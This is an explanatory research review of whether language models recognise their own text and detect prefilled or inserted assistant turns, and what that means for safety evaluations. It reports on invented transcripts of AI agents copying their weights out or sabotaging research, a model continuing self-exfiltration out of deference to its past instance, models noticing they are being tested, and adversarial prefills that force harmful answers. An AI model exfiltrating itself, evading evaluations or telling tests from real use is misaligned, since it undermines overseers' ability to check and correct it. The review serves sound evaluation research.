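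To see whether surprise affects entropy, G. and Lindsey gave Llama a fixed context and noted its entropy H. They then added a single token, ranging from the most likely one to much less likely ones, and measured the new entropy H′. The results roughly fitted a straight line:

ΔH/H ≈ a(S − H)/H + β

ΔH is H′ − H, the change in entropy. S − H is how much more surprising the token was than expected. The number a is the sensitivity to this excess, and β is the relative change in entropy after a token exactly as surprising as expected.

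Suppose H is 1 nat, a is 0.2 and β is 0 (these values are invented). A token with a surprise of 3 nats raises the entropy by 40%, to 1.4 nats, and a token with a surprise of 1 nat leaves it unchanged. If β were −0.3, the second token would lower the entropy to 0.7 nats.

The sensitivity to surprise, a, was similar for the post-trained model at the start of a chat reply and for both the post-trained and base models reading web text. β was near zero for both models on web text but strongly negative in chat. The basic response to surprise thus seems to come from pretraining, while post-training adds a drop in entropy in chat even when nothing unusual happens.

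This experiment doesn't establish that β is a sign of self-recognition. The chat measurements were all taken at the first token of a reply, which may determine much of the rest. The experiment also had no condition in which Llama read another model's words in the same chat format, so it can't separate the effect of authorship from that of the format.

Cao and colleagues found that base models' entropy rises as they write, but Yang and colleagues found that it usually falls. The link between surprise and entropy may explain this apparent conflict. Yang and colleagues sampled only from the most likely tokens, those making up 90% of the probability. This removes many surprising tokens, so the fitted relation would predict falling entropy. Likewise, when G. and Lindsey varied the *temperature*, a setting that controls how often a model picks unlikely tokens, base Llama's entropy stayed roughly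 flat at the standard setting and fell at lower ones.

Yang and colleagues also deliberately raised entropy by replacing the beginning of a model's context with random tokens and letting the model continue. The branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model wrote more. This happened in both base and post-trained models.

G. and Lindsey tested the proposed cause by steering Llama's internal states. They grouped the states by how surprising the incoming token was and averaged each group. Steering the model towards the high-surprise averages raised the entropy of its next prediction, and steering it towards the low-surprise averages lowered it. Llama also has an internal representation of its own entropy, but steering that representation across a range of 0.93 nats changed the actual entropy by only 0.04 nats in chat.

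These results support the idea that surprise is one cause of low entropy. They don't show how much surprise contributes to the gap between a model's own text and other models' text, and G. and Lindsey did not find out how the representation of surprise affects the output.

### Recognition or familiarity?

A model almost by definition assigns high probability to its own text. The low entropy might therefore be a response to likely text in general, regardless of who wrote it.

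*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) supports this explanation. It investigated why some models favour their own answers when choosing the better of two, and found that this was mostly a preference for likely text. The study measured likelihood using perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the words in a text higher probability on average. Most of the six models that could be tested preferred the answer with lower perplexity. For four of the six, whether the answer was the model's own made no clear difference once perplexity was taken into account.

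Text by another author can also make a model more confident. Yang and colleagues let a small post-trained Llama supply occasional words when a much larger base model was unsure how to continue. The base model's branching factor soon dropped.

The cross-model design rules out the possibility that one model's prose is easiest for every model to predict. It doesn't rule out familiarity in this sense, because each model may still assign the highest probability to its own answers. To test whether familiarity explains the result, researchers could compare a model's own answers with other answers that it considers equally probable. If its entropy were still lower on its own answers, likelihood alone would not explain the difference.

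How "familiar" a text is to a model depends on what comes before it, because the preceding text affects its likelihood. Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, tested how well perplexity separates four models' summaries of BBC articles from human ones. They used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen summary by the model has lower perplexity than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing would score 50%.

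| Model | With the original prompt | Summary alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | 99.7% | 32.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.2% | 47.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 99.4% | 47.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 97.1% | 52.3% |

The models' summaries were predictable when the request came before them, but not on their own. Without the request, the human summaries were more predictable for Ministral, perhaps because its training data included BBC text. So a text can be familiar to a model without being what it would write in response to a particular request, and the reverse is also possible.

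One of G. and Lindsey's results hints that Llama registers more than how likely the text is. They compared Llama's internal representations of entropy and surprise when the assistant's turns in a conversation were its own and when they came from a small Qwen model. The format stayed the same, but the directions representing these quantities were nearly at right angles in the two cases. If Llama registered only likelihood, it might be expected to use similar directions for both. But the Qwen model's replies probably also differed in style and quality, and the steering test showed that the entropy directions for Llama's own text have little effect on its output.

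For now, it is reasonable to say that a post-trained model "recognizes" its own text, if this means that the model responds differently to text it would have been likely to write in that position. There is no clear evidence that it also responds to whether it actually wrote the text.

### From behaviour to report

Low entropy doesn't by itself lead a model to claim it wrote a text. G. showed Llama famous passages it had memorised and could predict with very low entropy, such as lines of Shakespeare and the Declaration of Independence, but it almost never claimed to have written them. This agrees with Ackerman and Panickssery's finding that perplexity hardly predicted a smaller Llama's claims of authorship.

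Entropy seems to influence a model's claims of authorship, but not in a simple way. G. steered Llama along an internal direction related to the entropy of upcoming predictions and asked it whether it had written each of 40 summaries, 20 of its own and 20 by humans. Without steering, the average probability of "Me" was 0.85 for its own summaries and 0.16 for the human ones. Strong steering towards low entropy throughout the prompt raised both to about 0.99, and strong steering the other way lowered both to about 0.05.

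When G. steered only the tokens of the summary, however, the probability that Llama claimed its own summaries fell to about 0.06, whichever direction G. steered. Steering only the tokens *before* the summary towards low entropy raised the probability that it claimed human summaries to 0.71. Llama's claims therefore depend partly on a signal from the surrounding context and can't be based simply on low entropy within the text. G. and Lindsey also found that Llama uses a separate mechanism when it reports whether someone prefilled its answer.

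Post-training can even make a model's reports about authorship worse while the relevant information remains inside the model. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) studied the broader question of whether six base models and their post-trained versions could tell if a German text was written by a human or an AI. Simple classifiers could separate the two kinds of text well using the models' internal states. The models' answers did not separate them well, and often favored AI authorship more strongly for human texts than for AI texts. On average, post-training reduced the separation in the answers by 0.34 standard deviations.

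Laubrock then added 2,000 correctly labelled judgements about news texts to one model's fine-tuning data. The model's answers improved on newspaper and textbook passages but became systematically wrong on chat messages. The information that classifiers could find at the texts' tokens had changed little, so the extra training had mainly changed how the model used that information to answer.

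## Does a model notice when words have been put in its mouth?

A large post-trained model is usually more certain of what comes next when the preceding text is its own. That doesn't mean it can report when someone else has written under its tag, or that it will do anything about it. In 2026, Wang and colleagues measured both *detection*, which means saying that someone inserted assistant text, and *resistance*, which means returning to usual behaviour despite the insertion. The models they tested often did one without the other.

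### A test with harmless questions

Inserting an outrageous statement into a model's turn and seeing whether it objects would reveal little about whether the model can tell who wrote the statement. A well-trained model will probably refuse to continue "I want to take over the world because" no matter who wrote it. Political opinions raise a similar problem. A model that has learned to stay neutral can work out that a partisan answer is out of character, even if it can't tell what it wrote in this conversation.

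Wang and colleagues therefore used inconsequential questions, such as whether to knit a scarf or fold origami. GPT-5 wrote 3,000 of them, and 1,527 remained after the researchers removed near-duplicates. GPT-5 also rephrased each question in seven ways, and the researchers tested each model only on the questions it answered the same way all seven times. That left 652 questions for Claude Opus 4.5 and 346 for DeepSeek V3. If a model chose origami every time but recommends knitting after an insertion, the insertion is the likely cause.

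Eight models had enough stable preferences to take part. Each answered its own set of questions, so small differences between their scores mean little.

Inserted reasoning and openings broke off mid-sentence, and the model had to continue them. An inserted earlier turn was complete, and the user then asked for one final choice. Outsiders can't write into the hidden reasoning of closed models such as Claude, so for these models the inserted reasoning was a passage in the visible reply, marked as thinking.

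In the main test, the model had written the insertions in a separate conversation, where it was instructed to argue for a particular choice. They were the model's own in the "weights" sense of "I wrote this", but they counted as foreign because the model hadn't produced them in the current conversation.

After the model replied, the researchers told it that someone might have inserted text and asked it to answer "me" or "not me" without any reasoning. GPT-5 separately judged whether the model's final choice went against the inserted text.

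Some insertions argued against the model's usual choice, and others, which served as a control, argued for it. A model that usually chooses origami might flag inserted praise of knitting only because that opinion is unusual for it. If it also flags inserted praise of origami, it must be using some other clue, because that opinion matches its usual choice.

### How often models notice

When the insertion went against its preference, Opus 4.5 flagged about 35% of altered reasoning, about 35% of altered openings and 9% of altered earlier turns. It flagged none of its genuine replies.

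Claude Sonnet 4.5 noticed far more, flagging 89% of altered reasoning and 66% of altered openings, with a false alarm rate of at most 4%. Four of the eight models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3) flagged almost nothing. In *Current LLMs seem to rarely detect CoT tampering* (2025), Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues had already suggested that models rarely notice altered reasoning. CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer.

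These rates depend heavily on how the researchers ask. When they asked Opus 4.5 only whether it had written every word of its previous turns, without mentioning prefills, it did worse on every kind of insertion. When it could reason before answering, its balanced accuracy on altered reasoning reached 96%, and under the strongest prompting it detected 95% of those insertions. For earlier turns, balanced accuracy rose from near chance to about 70% when the model could reason first or when the researchers explained in the question how prefills work and which signs to look for.

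These results may mean that Opus 4.5 usually has the evidence but doesn't use it when it answers immediately. But when a question lists the signs of tampering, the model also learns what to look for, so the higher figures show what it can find on a second reading once it has been prepared. They don't show what it noticed while it was writing.

Adding a warning at the start of the conversation raised Opus 4.5's detection by 24 to 28 percentage points and its resistance by 17 to 45, depending on where the insertion was. But the warning also made the model more likely to depart from the earlier turn when that turn was genuine, which it did 12% of the time, up from 1%.

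When Opus 4.5 could explain its verdict, its reasons depended on where the text had been inserted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sorted 2,322 of these explanations. For altered reasoning, Opus cited something odd about the structure in 97% of explanations, chiefly the visible thinking tag, which it rarely writes for casual questions. For altered openings, it cited a voice that didn't sound like its own in 77%, and experiences or preferences that it doesn't have in 57%. In one case, it objected to a stated liking for chewy gummies because it has never tasted anything. For altered earlier turns, it cited a contradiction between the earlier answer and the final one in half of the explanations. That contradiction often exists only because Opus has just changed the answer, so rejecting the inserted answer can create the evidence Opus uses to detect it.

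These explanations may not give the real cause. The genuine replies that Wang and colleagues print for the reasoning test also contain a thinking tag. If those replies are typical, a model that reacted only to the tag would have flagged them too.

### Noticing and turning back

When text contradicting its usual preference was inserted into its reasoning, Opus 4.5 returned to that preference 48.6% of the time and flagged the insertion about 35% of the time. The table shows how often it did one without the other.

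| Where the text was inserted | Flagged it, but kept to the inserted choice | Returned to its own choice, but didn't flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier turn | 4% | 28% |

When the inserted text is the opening of a reply, the model has to continue from the middle of a sentence, and it usually finishes the argument even if it disowns the text a moment later. When the inserted text is an earlier turn, the model starts a fresh reply to a new question and can give its normal answer. Detection scores and resistance were almost uncorrelated (0.08) across all models, places and directions.

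In 596 cases, Opus 4.5 abandoned an inserted answer and returned to its usual one. Of these continuations, 63% contained a phrase such as "actually" or "on reflection". About 40% drifted to the usual answer without acknowledging the change, and 27% openly corrected the earlier position. A model can make an open correction without detecting that the earlier answer was inserted. After the researchers inserted an answer favouring a manicured lawn, Opus switched to a wildflower garden and explained that its first answer, which it had not written, had leaned towards "what's conventionally valued". When asked, it accepted the inserted answer as its own.

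The gap between resistance and detection widens on serious subjects. Wang and colleagues repeated the test with 331 items about ethics and about an AI's own conduct, such as whether the model would say that increasing its power is its highest priority. Opus 4.5's resistance to altered reasoning rose from 48.7% to 86.8%, but its balanced accuracy at detection fell from 67.2% to 52.7%, close to guessing. In one item, the inserted turn condemned waking a niece for school as immoral. Opus reversed the verdict and apologised for "overthinking it to an absurd degree". It denied writing the text in almost none of its 493 corrections on these items. Instead, it blamed the question for being loaded or treated the inserted view as its own mistake.

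These results make it risky to conclude that a model noticed inserted text just because it went back to its usual answer. It may simply hold that opinion strongly. Resistance rose steeply with the consistency of the model's original preference, while detection stayed flat.

### Style and preference

The researchers varied style and opinion separately to find out what causes each response. They had four other models reword the insertions while keeping the arguments and the recommended choice the same.

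The effect sizes are *odds ratios*. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and an odds ratio is the number by which a change multiplies them. Rewording by another model multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7 for Opus 4.5, 5.7 for Sonnet 4.5 and 22.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5. If Opus 4.5 had been flagging 10% of insertions, rewording would raise that to about 34%. Reversing the recommended choice had a smaller effect on all three models, with odds ratios of about 1.7 or 1.8, and for Haiku the effect could be due to chance.

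Resistance followed the opposite pattern. Rewording made essentially no difference on average, while reversing the choice multiplied the odds of resistance by 6.5 to 32.4, depending on the model.

Part of that second effect follows from how the researchers define resistance. If a model ignores an insertion and answers as it always does, it counts as resisting when the insertion opposed its preference and as complying when the insertion agreed with it. The large odds ratios show that models have stable preferences that survive an insertion, but not that the models noticed the insertion. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the two explanations without looking inside the models.

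The finding that style drives detection also holds mainly for Claude. Gemini 3 Flash responded to the opinion (an odds ratio of 3.7) but not to the rewording. Some models appear to respond very little to style. When Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote the insertions in pirate dialect, DeepSeek V3 accepted all 2,076 as its own (across all three insertion places), while Opus 4.5 flagged 93% of its pirate insertions. Gemma 3 27B flagged only 1% of insertions in all capitals but 96% of those in a cutesy internet dialect full of stutters and "uwu". So a model that seems unable to detect insertions may still detect a larger mismatch, although a silly voice can also lead a model to play along.

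Detection fell instead when the model under test, which again wrote the insertions, had five of its own genuine answers to imitate. Opus 4.5's detection fell from about 35% to 6% for reasoning, and to zero for openings and earlier turns. Sonnet 4.5's detection of altered reasoning fell from 89% to 4%.

These imitations still argued against the models' preferences, so they conflicted with what the models had been about to say. The trace of that intended answer is the hardest clue to forge. If the models' quick verdicts had relied much on this conflict, those verdicts should have survived the change of style. They almost disappeared, which suggests that Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were mostly judging whether the text sounded like them. Resistance fell much less, so the trace may still exist inside the models and affect what they write.

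### Transcripts of real work

Evaluators often give a model a long record of an agent's work and have it continue from where the record stops. Wang and colleagues used 500 invented transcripts in which an AI agent does something seriously wrong, such as copying its own weights to another computer or sabotaging research. They cut each transcript off late in the misconduct, had the model write the next message, and then asked it whether the earlier messages were its own. Opus 4.5 said the earlier messages were not its own in 88% of the transcripts.

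The 88% seems far better than Opus 4.5's near-chance score on the serious preference questions, but Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the transcripts, so Opus had a lot of text from another model to judge by. More importantly, there is no false-alarm rate to compare the 88% with. Current models seldom misbehave so badly on their own, so the researchers had no genuine transcripts of Opus 4.5 doing so and can't tell whether it would have disowned its own misconduct just as readily.

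Tests on harmless work showed that such a control matters a great deal. Six models each fixed bugs in real software (the SWE-bench benchmark), carried out harmless tasks as agents, and chatted about everyday topics with an AI model playing the user. The researchers then showed each model its own transcripts and those of the others. The table's first figure is balanced accuracy for a plain question about who had written the messages, and the second is for a question that explained prefills in detail.

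| Model | Bug fixing | Agent tasks | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0%, 76.7% | 50.0%, 73.2% | 52.3%, 52.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.3%, 86.3% | 49.3%, 63.2% | 49.8%, 58.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0%, 58.2% | 73.0%, 77.7% | 74.0%, 72.9% |

A general ability to recognise its own turns should help a model with both code and conversation, but Opus 4.5 did well on code and very badly on conversation, while GPT-5.2 did the reverse. Changing the question could also undo a good result. Opus 4.5's score on bug fixing dropped from 80.0% to 52.2% when the researchers asked it to reason first. Opus 4.6 tended strongly to deny writing bug-fixing transcripts, including most of its own successful ones, so it would have scored very well on a test that contained only transcripts it hadn't written.

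GPT-5.2 and the Gemini models were more likely to claim a bug fix as their own if it had worked. When shown a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed it and added, "I remember the whole thinking process," though it had no such memory. Wang and colleagues call this pattern *success bias* and suggest that the models partly treat a question about authorship as one about credit. Success bias differs from rating one's own actions leniently because the quality of the work affects whom the model names as the author. A model might also reason that it is competent and so probably wrote the competent version. That inference is sensible when the alternative is a weak model, but it will often fail when the other candidates are about as good.

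An even less relevant clue came from Inspect, the software used to run the tests. Inspect stores an identifying code with each GPT-5.2 message. When the researchers reloaded those messages for another model, Inspect could add the code to the end of the text in a hidden tag. The tag didn't appear in Inspect's transcript viewer, but the model read it. Opus 4.5 gave the tag as a reason for disowning some messages, saying it wouldn't put hidden tracking data in a reply.

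Its conclusion was correct, but the clue would be useless if someone cleaned up the file. The tags changed Opus 4.5's attribution rate by 24 percentage points on chats and by 8.5 points in the opposite direction on bug fixing. The researchers found the cause by examining the raw requests sent to the model, which an experimenter who relies on the viewer would never see.

### When nobody asks

The models' own transcripts differ from one another in length, format and success, so Wang and colleagues also ran a test in which every model read the same conversations. They took 198 conversations from public collections and replaced one assistant turn in each, usually with text by another model. Fourteen models rated from 0 to 100 how likely a given turn was to have come from a different source than the other assistant turns.

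AUROC here is the chance that a randomly chosen replaced turn gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen original, with ties counting half, so guessing scores 0.5. Unlike balanced accuracy, it doesn't depend on a model's threshold between "me" and "not me", so a model that rarely answers "not me" and one that often does can score the same.

Opus 4.6 had the best result, 0.80. Its ratings for replaced and original turns were about 1.2 standard deviations apart. Using that distance as X in the formula for choosing between two texts, Φ(X/√2), also gives about 0.80. Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.76, Opus 4.5 0.75 and GPT-5.2 0.66. GPT-4.1 Mini scored 0.34, well below chance, so it tended to rate the originals as more suspicious than the replacements. Results varied little with which of six models had written the replacement.

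The score of 0.80 measures how well the tested model could spot a turn that didn't match the others. It doesn't measure self-recognition, because the model hadn't written the rest of the conversation either. In one conversation with short, casual replies, the inserted turn was a formal list of sources for crime statistics. Claude Sonnet 4 rated it 85 out of 100 for tampering because of the shift in style.

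Models could often tell that a turn was wrong without finding the sentences responsible. Opus 4.6 scored only 0.12 on an F1 measure of whether it marked the right sentences, while GPT-4o-mini, with an AUROC of 0.36, scored 0.55. The measure may favour indiscriminate marking, because in many cases the whole turn was foreign. Sonnet 4 marked one of the 13 sentences in the crime-statistics reply. In *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text*, Zhu, Bassman and colleagues tested six models on a related task, finding the altered part of a story the model had written. Across 36,000 stories, the models did somewhat better than chance, but accuracy varied widely with the pair of models involved.

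The researchers also gave the 14 models the same conversations as message histories and asked them to continue helping, without asking about tampering. They collected 38,808 replies, and every model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of its own. In one conversation about a Holocaust denier, the researchers had replaced an assistant turn with an irrelevant passage about the software LangChain. Sonnet 4 rated the chance of tampering at 100 when asked, but when simply told to continue, it carried on as though the passage weren't there. In the conversation with the formal list of crime statistics, it adopted the style that it had called suspicious when asked.

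The few exceptions all came from Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. In one, an inserted turn had the assistant boasting about fraud, and Opus 4.5 replied that the statements were "not things I would actually say".

A model may notice that a transcript has been doctored and not mention it, because models are trained to be helpful and users seldom want such a remark. But the finding does limit what we can conclude from the prompted scores. Asking a model about tampering gives it a reason to inspect the text, and it may not have suspected anything until then.

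Some of the same researchers had put more weight on these limits in a March 2026 forum post, three months before the paper. In that post, *Prefill awareness*, Africa, Souly and colleagues described the ability as inconsistent across models and datasets, shallow, and rarely spontaneous. The June paper calls it "substantial" in frontier models. The two descriptions are compatible, since a model can be quite good at finding insertions under some conditions and fail under others. The March description is more informative about how models understand their own words, but the June one is the safer assumption when designing a test, because a tested model needs only one clue that works.

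Open models seem to have difficulty telling whether they meant to give a reply that someone else had started for them with a prefill. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026), ten open models claimed to have intended an average of 27.3% of such replies, and none reliably recognised that a prefill had led it to a harmful answer.

### What this does to safety tests

Evaluators put words in a model's mouth to test situations that are hard to reach otherwise. For example, an evaluator who wants to know whether a model would continue stealing its own weights can't wait for it to start. The transcripts of misconduct were written for this purpose, and newer models generally do well on them. GPT-5.2 declined to continue the misconduct about 94% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 about 92%, compared with 58% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku.

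The improvement might mean that newer models are better behaved, or that they are better at recognising misconduct, noticing that they didn't write the transcript, or telling that they are in a test. Haiku 4.5 did better than the larger and slightly older Sonnet 4.5, which declined about 76% of the time, so better understanding of the transcripts can't be the whole explanation.

A model that behaves well only when it decides it didn't write the record might behave differently if it had begun the misconduct itself. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 system card, the safety report for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, which found that once Opus 4 believed it had started to copy itself out of Anthropic's control, it generally continued. Anthropic described this as too much deference to a past instance of itself. If a newer model stops because it recognises that it didn't write the earlier text,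 the test won't show whether it still defers too much to its past instances.

A deceptive model would find it hard to exploit this consistently. It would have to distinguish planted misconduct from its own, denounce the planted misconduct every time, and never reveal its own. No current model is close to attributing text that accurately on ordinary transcripts. But a test can give misleading results even when the model isn't deceptive, because a model is less committed to text that sounds unfamiliar.

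The preference tests suggest that detection has only a weak link to behaviour, since the two hardly correlated and Opus 4.5 often went along with openings it then disowned. But a warning about prefills made it both more suspicious and more resistant, so a model can act on the idea that it did not write words attributed to it, at least when someone has given it that idea. In the misconduct tests, the model was asked about authorship only after it had continued the transcript, so the tests don't show whether it was suspicious earlier.

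A model that notices a prefill hasn't necessarily noticed that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended the technique to ordinary developers as a way to skip preambles, get answers in a fixed format or keep Claude in character. A model that found a half-written answer in its own turn could therefore reasonably conclude that it was working for a customer. That conclusion is less safe for newer Claude models, whose public interface rejects unfinished assistant turns. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) describes how its agent-building software automatically adds a user message after any conversation that ends with an assistant turn. The restriction also prevents outside researchers from repeating, on these models, the tests in which Claude had to finish a sentence that someone else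 had begun.

Evaluators can reduce the problem. In the imitation test, giving the writer of the insertion a handful of the model's genuine answers removed most of the cues that Claude models use to detect it. Evaluators can also check the raw requests for stray tags, and include genuine transcripts to see whether a model that disowns planted text also disowns its own. Wang and colleagues recommend that developers track detection before release and report it separately from resistance. These measures are least effective in the cases where evaluators most need them, such as planted text that shows a model sabotaging research. If the model never does this, there are no genuine examples to imitate, and even if the writer imitates its ordinary style, the content is still a clue.

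The newest models in the study, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, are no longer the most capable. Desai and colleagues found that later models can name the company behind a text almost every time. Because style was Claude's main clue to insertions, current models may well notice more of them than these figures indicate. Their resistance to insertions need not improve at the same pace. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model is slightly more susceptible to prefills than Sonnet 4.6, although it resists misuse better in general. It also says much more often that it may be in an evaluation, and its internal representations can largely distinguish evaluations from real use. Even if an evaluator makes the inserted words sound exactly like Sonnet 5, the rest of the situation will therefore still have to be convincing.

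## How does a model decide whether it meant what it appears to have said?

When people say the wrong word, they usually know at once that they meant another. A user can ask a model whether it meant to say a word that appears under its tag. The model could answer by consulting a *stored intention*, comparing the word with traces in the cache of what the model was about to say. Or it could *recompute*, by rereading the conversation and working out from scratch what it would have said.

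Both methods normally give the same result, because the same model makes the same prediction from the same text. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change what the model has stored without changing the text.

### A word the model didn't choose

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this on nine versions of Claude. The user's message gave a sentence, such as one about a crooked painting, and asked which word came to mind. Lindsey put a random word, such as "bread", in the assistant's turn in place of the model's own reply. When the user then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?", Claude usually answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

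Lindsey then made the model's earlier activations look as though bread had been on its mind. The first step was to record the model's working state just before it answered a request to talk about bread, and to subtract the average state for 100 other words:

v = h(bread) − average of h(other words)

In the conversation about the painting, Lindsey added a multiple of this vector to the working state at every token of the sentence. Ackerman and Panickssery steered a small Llama model in the same way, but Lindsey's vector represents a topic. It comes from a moment when the model was about to talk about bread, so adding it may imitate a plan to say "bread".

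The words in the conversation stayed the same, but Claude Opus 4.1 now often accepted "bread" as intended and made up a reason for it. In one of Lindsey's examples, it gave a plausible explanation of why the forced word had come to mind, and stuck to it. In the "bread" example, its explanation was so strange that it backed down before the end of its reply.

Lindsey repeated the test with 50 random sentence-word pairs and had another model judge whether each reply disowned the word. Two comparisons show when the planted concept matters.

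| Planted concept | Where Lindsey planted it | Effect on Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nowhere | Usually disowns the word |
| The forced word | In the sentence, before the forced word | Disowns it much less often |
| A different word | In the sentence, before the forced word | No such effect |
| The forced word | In the question, after the forced word | No such effect |

Injecting an unrelated concept did not work, as it would have if any disturbance made the model careless about what it accepted. Injecting "bread" in the final question did not work either, as it should have if the word seemed apt only because the concept was active while the model was answering. Lindsey also tested whether the model could still copy out the sentence word for word, in case the injection had overwritten it with something about bread.

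The model's judgment therefore depends on its internal state at earlier positions, because a model that recomputed everything from the words alone would not have changed its answer. But the experiment doesn't show how complete the stored intention was. The model uses the sentence's altered values when it processes the tokens between the sentence and the reply, so the prediction stored just before the reply probably shifted towards "bread". If the model went back to the sentence and worked out its answer again, it would also find altered values and could arrive at "bread". Lindsey describes a range of possibilities, from the raw input to a nearly complete prediction.

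An attention layer could compare the word that appeared with the word the model had predicted. A later token's query would carry the word that appeared, an earlier token's key would carry the predicted word, and a close match would indicate that the word was expected. Lindsey suggests that *concordance heads*, parts of the attention layers that check for agreement, may work this way. Such a check would be useful even if the model had no notion of intention, because information about how likely recent tokens were helps predict the next one. It also resembles comparator accounts of human action, in which people recognise an act as theirs when its result matches their prediction.

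The effect was largest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, and smaller in many of the others. In Opus 4.1, planting the concept slightly past the middle layer had the strongest effect, while planting it about two-thirds of the way through the model had none. Yet the later depth worked best in another of Lindsey's tests, in which the model had to report a concept planted in its activations. So the mechanism a model uses for one kind of self-report may not help with another.

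### Think of a food

Most real prefills are less odd than "bread" in reply to a sentence about a painting. G. and Lindsey studied a more ordinary conflict, in which the inserted text is a sensible answer that the model was unlikely to give. They wrote eight pairs of prompts with equal numbers of tokens. In one pair, the open prompt is "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and the specific prompt asks the model to describe haggis and explain why it finds it interesting.

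Researchers collected 50 replies to each open prompt from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and 50 from its base model. In all eight domains, the post-trained model named its most common topic more often than the base model did, and it named fewer different topics. The choice of topic is therefore predictable, though a model could in principle still make that choice while writing its first few words.

The next test forced the topic. Asked to describe haggis, Llama begins with "Haggis is", and the researchers used those words as a prefill. After the specific prompt, the prefill is exactly what the model would have written. After the open prompt, it commits the model to a food that it probably wouldn't have picked. Llama's entropy over the rest of the reply was higher after the open prompt in every domain. (One sentence in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the caption of the figure and the surrounding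 argument agree on this one.)

The base model showed the reverse pattern, which suggests that an open question doesn't leave every model less certain about how to continue. "Haggis is" may make the base model more certain by narrowing down a question that it would otherwise have answered in many ways. The post-trained model behaves as though it had already narrowed down its answer and the prefill conflicted with that choice. Some of the extra entropy may come from the form of the prefill, since a reply to "Think of a food" would more naturally begin by announcing the model's choice. A prefill in the same form about the model's favourite food would show how much the topic matters.

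G. and Lindsey then asked Llama to say explicitly whether its answer had been prefilled. A system message told Llama that researchers had written the start of its answer in half of all cases. Llama had to answer the question, check its answer for signs of this, and finish with "prefilled" or "not prefilled".

Before the verdict, the researchers swapped part of the cache. They replaced the stored keys and values at the user's tokens with those from the other prompt in the pair, which is why the prompts needed equal numbers of tokens. The assistant's answer and its own cache entries could stay as they were. In the haggis example, the swap works in both directions:

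- **A genuine answer looks inserted.** Llama answers the open prompt freely and writes about, say, pizza. It would normally conclude that nobody had prefilled the answer. With the cache from the haggis prompt in place of its own, it concludes that somebody did.
- **An inserted answer looks genuine.** The researchers force "Haggis is" after the open prompt, and Llama would normally report a prefill. With the cache from the haggis prompt, it accepts the opening as its own.

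G. and Lindsey could produce the false alarm in all eight domains, but they had to choose when to start the swap, because starting at the first generated token worked in only five. They tested the other direction in the five domains where short prefills reliably triggered detection. Before the swap, the probability of the verdict "prefilled" was between 0.56 and 0.99. Afterward, it fell below 0.01 in four domains and to 0.16 in the fifth, chemical elements.

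The swap still worked if the researchers waited until Llama had finished its answer and was about to analyse it. The model therefore makes the comparison when the task requires a judgement, rather than deciding as it reads the inserted words and looking up a stored label later. This may partly explain why the models that Wang and colleagues tested almost never mentioned tampering unless someone asked.

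#### Surprise without a report

G. and Lindsey tested whether the verdict might simply reflect the model's surprise at an inserted opening, which also raises its entropy. They calculated how the cache swap changed the output of each attention layer, then split that change into a part along the directions they had found for entropy and surprise and a part orthogonal to all of them. Adding only the orthogonal part reproduced the whole flip in the verdict, while adding only the entropy and surprise part left the verdict unchanged.

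The information that determines the model's judgment therefore does not pass through the known entropy signal. A model can become less certain after a prefill and still label the words as its own. The test provides weaker evidence about what happens next, because later layers could still turn a topic mismatch into something like surprise before the model answers.

#### What was in the cache?

G. and Lindsey interpret the swap as replacing a stored intention, but the cache at the user's tokens also encodes the user's question. The swapped-in values come from a prompt that asks about haggis, so a model that uses them would have access to that question as well as to any plan to discuss haggis.

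Suppose Llama stored no intention and only checked whether the answer suited the question. It would flag an essay on pizza as a prefill, because that is an odd response to a request about haggis, but it would not flag an answer beginning "Haggis is". The experiment produced these same results, so it doesn't rule out this explanation. Lindsey's forced-word test is better on this point, because the planted concept didn't alter the request and the model could still read the original sentence.

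Swapping caches between two *open* prompts would be more informative. If two wordings of "think of a food" led Llama to different foods, the swap would change the intended food but keep the request essentially the same.

The experiment largely rules out style as the explanation, because the prefills were Llama's own words from the neighbouring prompt. That seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that Claude relied mostly on style. The difference may come from the task, since Llama had a list of things to look for and wrote an analysis before its verdict, whereas Claude had to answer at once. A forced topic may also be easier to notice than a forced preference for knitting over origami.

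Llama's written analyses don't reveal how it reached its verdicts. In one example, it correctly reported a prefill in an answer about a colour and explained that the first sentence was more poetic than its usual tone. But in the cache swaps, the same opening can receive the opposite verdict when only the stored values for the user's message change. An explanation that mentions only the opening's style therefore probably leaves out something that affected the verdict.

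### Disowning harmful replies

In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim asked ten open models Lindsey's question. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and had 3 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers gave each model 1,085 harmful requests, once normally and once with a prefill that started a compliant answer. In a follow-up message, they asked whether the model had meant its reply or had given it by accident.

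A low rate of claiming forced replies proves little by itself, because a model might disown everything. The researchers therefore subtract one rate from another to get the *recognition gap*:

recognition gap = share of normal replies claimed − share of forced replies claimed

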